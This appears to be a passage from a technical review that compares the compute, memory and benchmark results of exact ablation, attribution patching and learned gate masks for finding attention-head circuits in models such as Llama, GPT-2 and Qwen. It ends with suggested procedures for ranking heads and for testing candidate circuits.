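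Researchers do run exact sweeps on models of this size. In *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026) masked the heads of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct one by one, using 384 to 768 reasoning problems for calibration. Each model has 1,024 heads, so one forward pass per head per problem comes to about 393,000 to 786,000 passes per model.

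The score was the average rise in loss on the correct text. Masking a head occasionally caused a very large rise on a few problems, so Sheth and colleagues divided the problems into three or five groups and took the median of the group averages. The average over a small sample can be unreliable even when the effect on each prompt is measured exactly.

Sheth and colleagues used the scores to prune individual weights. They multiplied each weight's size by a factor from 1 to 10, depending on its head's score, and removed the weights with the smallest products first. With 20% of its weights removed, Llama scored 70.8% on a set of difficult science questions, compared with 43.9% under Wanda, which scores each weight by its size and the size of its input. Wanda did better on school mathematics, with 72.1% against 65.4%. With 50% of the weights removed, Llama's performance largely collapsed under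 the head-based method, which had no direct measurements for the MLPs. They did not compare their scores with gradient estimates, so the study shows that the sweep is feasible but not that pruning needed it.

### Where gradients save the most

The case for gradients quickly gets stronger as researchers divide the model into smaller parts. The next table uses the same assumptions for Llama-3.1-8B and 100 prompt pairs. Its connection counts follow the method Li and Janson used for GPT-2 small, with separate inputs for each head's queries, keys and values.

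| Parts to ablate one at a time | Number per prompt pair | Time for an exact sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1,024 | 7 minutes |
| Heads, separately at each token | 102,400 | 11 hours |
| MLP neurons | 458,752 | 2.1 days |
| Connections between components | about 1.6 million | 7.4 days |
| MLP neurons, separately at each token | about 46 million | 212 days |

Attribution patching takes only seconds in every row. In a more extreme case from Kramár and colleagues, DeepMind's language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

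Compute for both methods grows in proportion to the number of prompts, so the absolute difference between them grows too. With 10,000 pairs, the exact sweep over whole heads would take 11 hours on the 8B model and 21 days on the 70B model. Attribution patching would take 3 minutes on the 8B model and 23 minutes on the 70B model.

### What the backward pass needs in memory

A forward pass can discard most of a layer's intermediate results as soon as the next layer has its input. A backward pass needs those results, so the software keeps them for every layer. The extra memory this takes can make a gradient method impossible on hardware that easily runs exact ablation.

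At 16 bits per weight, the weights of the 8B and 70B Llama models take about 16 GB and 140 GB. Suppose the software stores 15 numbers per residual stream channel for each token at each layer, a rough figure for this architecture with frozen weights. A 100-token prompt then adds about 0.4 GB in the 8B model and 2 GB in the 70B model, and a batch of 20 such prompts adds about 8 GB and 39 GB. This added memory grows in proportion to prompt length, or to the square of the length if the software stores the full attention pattern.

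Checkpointing reduces this storage by keeping only the residual stream at the start of each layer and recomputing the rest during the backward pass. For the batch of 20, this lowers the extra memory to roughly 0.8 GB and 3 GB. The recomputation adds one forward pass, which raises the compute for a training step by a third. If the gates are random, the recomputation must reuse the same draws, or the gradient will be computed for a different set of gates.

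Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. At 4 bits, the weights take about 4 GB for the smaller model and 35 GB for the 70B model, so even the 70B model should fit on one 80 GB GPU for gate training with checkpointing. Gradients can still pass through the frozen weights. However, quantisation does not shrink the stored activations, and it slightly changes the model, so a head's effect may differ from its effect in the original. Researchers should therefore measure the most important heads again at full precision.

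Gates on connections need much more memory than gates on heads. Edge Pruning, which dates from 2024, learns a hard concrete gate for every connection. Instead of one shared residual stream, it gives component $i$ its own input,

$$\sum_{j<i}\big[z_{ji}\,y_j + (1-z_{ji})\,\tilde y_j\big],$$

where $y_j$ and $\tilde y_j$ are an earlier component's outputs on the original and contrasting prompts, and $z_{ji}$ is the gate on the connection between them. The software therefore has to keep every component's output separately instead of adding them up. In Llama-3.1-8B, the outputs on one 100-token prompt would take about 0.9 GB at the full width of the stream, before counting the contrasting prompt or the separate inputs.

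Haider and colleagues measured time and peak memory for four methods on GPT-2 small. Their own method has no gates on connections.

| Method | Time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching of connections | 21 seconds | 72.8 GB |
| Edge Pruning | 2,756 seconds | 33.4 GB |
| DiscoGP | 2,926 seconds | 17.6 GB |
| Haider and colleagues' gates | 350 seconds | 6.3 GB |

The highest memory figure is due to the implementation, which loaded the whole dataset as one batch. Smaller batches would give the same average scores with far less memory. Comparing Haider and colleagues' gates with Edge Pruning is more informative, since both train masks with contrasting activations.

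### Gradient scores against learned masks

*MIB* ran both kinds of method on the same tasks, though mostly on connections. It defines faithfulness with the logit difference $m$:

$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{everything ablated})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{everything ablated})} .$$

CMD is the area between $f$ and 1 as the share of connections in the circuit rises from 0 to 1. Lower scores are better. The questions in the multiple-choice task are about the colour of an object, and the prompt contains the answer.

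| Method | GPT-2 small, IOI | Qwen-2.5-0.5B, IOI | Qwen-2.5-0.5B, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching of connections | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Path integration at each layer's activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Uniform gradient sampling (learned mask) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
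| Attribution patching of components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Path integration for components | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

Exact patching measures the effect of each single connection without error, but on both Qwen tasks it produced much worse circuits than gradient estimates did. *MIB* suggests that this may be partly because exact patching is so slow that the researchers had to use fewer examples. Another reason is that the effects of patching connections one at a time do not predict the effect of patching several together. Ranking the methods by how closely they match exact single-head effects could reverse their order.

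*MIB* measures a circuit's size in connections and counts all the outgoing connections of every component the circuit keeps. A circuit made of whole heads therefore cannot be as small as one that picks individual connections, so the poor scores for whole components do not mean that heads are the wrong unit. The benchmark does not establish which method is best for choosing among heads.

CMD also gives little weight to small circuits. If a method's circuits failed completely with up to 2% of the connections and matched the full model from 5% upwards, its CMD would be about 0.03 with the sizes that *MIB* tests, the same as attribution patching's score on IOI in GPT-2 small. This helps explain why attribution patching has a good CMD there but did badly when Haider and colleagues tested it on the same model and task. With 3.3% of the connections left, its circuit preferred the right name on none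 of the test prompts. Edge Pruning's circuit, with 5.2% of the connections, did so on 95.2%.

A shared task in 2025 invited other teams to submit methods to the benchmark. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined gradient scores with Edge Pruning. They ranked the EAP-IG scores within each layer, turned the ranks into starting probabilities for the gates, and trained for 1,000 steps. They also averaged scores from several methods. The table gives averages over the same three model-task combinations on a private test set. Higher CPR is better.

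| Method | CMD | CPR |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 1.59 |
| Edge Pruning started from EAP-IG | 0.04 | 1.75 |
| Average of three gradient methods | 0.04 | 1.59 |
| Average of all four | 0.03 | 1.83 |

Training the gates improved CPR but not CMD, so in this experiment the extra training would not have helped a researcher who wants a circuit that behaves like the full model. Mondorf and colleagues also used separate validation prompts to search for training settings that did well on a combination of the two metrics, a step that EAP-IG does not need.

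In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) found no clear winner because the best method depended on the metric. Another team did well on the CMD metric by discarding connections whose scores changed sign between resampled datasets, a check that needs no mask training. Arad and colleagues did not compare running times but suggest that methods with similar scores may differ greatly in compute.

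### Comparisons at a fixed size or loss

Learned masks look stronger when researchers compare methods at one small circuit size instead of averaging over many sizes. Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) compared methods on IOI in GPT-2 small with about 94% of the connections removed, in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*. Their hybrid method uses attribution patching to discard the least promising connections, then runs Edge Pruning on the rest. They measured accuracy against the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand.

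| Method | Accuracy | Logit difference | KL divergence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.698 | 3.13 | – | 4 seconds |
| Edge Pruning | 0.772 | 3.48 | 0.190 | 2,921 seconds |
| Hybrid | 0.759 | 3.42 | 0.188 | 1,579 seconds |

The hybrid took 46% less time than Edge Pruning with almost the same results. It also kept four heads that stop the name movers from attending to the repeated name. Attribution patching alone lost some of these heads when it had to produce a small circuit, because their individual scores were low. The first cut therefore has to keep plenty of heads, but it can still remove a redundant head whose score is close to zero, and later training cannot restore it. Gu and colleagues tested only one model and one task, and had not yet tuned the cut-off.

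Gao and colleagues measured how small a circuit could be at a given task loss. At every loss they tried, learned pruning produced much smaller circuits than keeping the units with the highest gradient scores. This is a demanding test for gradient scores because they are normally computed on the intact model, and setting nearly everything outside the circuit to its mean activation moves the model far from that state.

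The learned masks also received far more compute. Gao and colleagues ran 256 pruning jobs to tune the settings for each combination of model and task, and the results were generally poor at first but dramatically better by the end. Under the worked budget, 256 fits would take 17 GPU-hours on the 8B model and about six days on the 70B model. The units they pruned were also much smaller than heads, so the advantage may not be the same size for heads.

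Haider and colleagues' results bear more directly on choosing heads. On IOI in Llama-3.1-8B, their gates removed 91% of the heads, leaving about 92. They report that the choice of heads was highly consistent across five seeds in Llama-3.2-1B, unlike the roles in causal head gating. They also needed less tuning, with a few preliminary runs to set the size penalty. But they did not compare their gates with a gradient-based circuit of heads on the Llama models, so it remains unclear how much training the gates helped at that scale.

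### Choosing a procedure

To rank single heads, researchers should first work out the price of an exact sweep. If it is affordable, there is no approximation error to worry about. Otherwise, they can screen with gradients:

1. Run attribution patching on all the prompts, and keep both the signed and the absolute averages.
2. Patch the 100 heads with the largest estimates.
3. Patch 50 heads drawn at random from the rest. If any of them has an effect comparable to those in the top group, extend the patching further down the ranking.

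On Llama-3.1-70B with 100 pairs, this takes 15,400 passes and about 9 minutes instead of 5 hours. The random sample can also supply the shared correction used in Guided-AP.

Finding a sufficient set calls for a different order of work:

1. Fix the replacement value, the metric and an acceptable loss in advance.
2. Score all heads with joint path integration, and test the top-ranked sets at about ten sizes. Each test takes one forward pass per prompt.
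3. If a set of acceptable size passes, stop there. If not, train gates on the heads, leaving out at most those with the very lowest scores.
4. Repeat the training with several seeds, binarise each mask and measure the loss again on new prompts.

Starting the gates from gradient scores may shorten training, but it also pushes every seed towards the same heads. If the researcher wants to know whether other circuits exist, the gates should start from random values in at least some seeds.

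Testing a proposed set of heads requires no gradients or gates. For each prompt, one run ablates the set, another ablates everything else, and 100 more ablate random sets with the same number of heads in each layer. Including the stored activations, this takes 10,400 passes for 100 pairs, or about 40 seconds on the 8B model and 6 minutes on the 70B model. For a set of 30 heads, another 30 runs per prompt can ablate one member at a time while the rest of the set stays on, which shows whether each head is necessary to the set.
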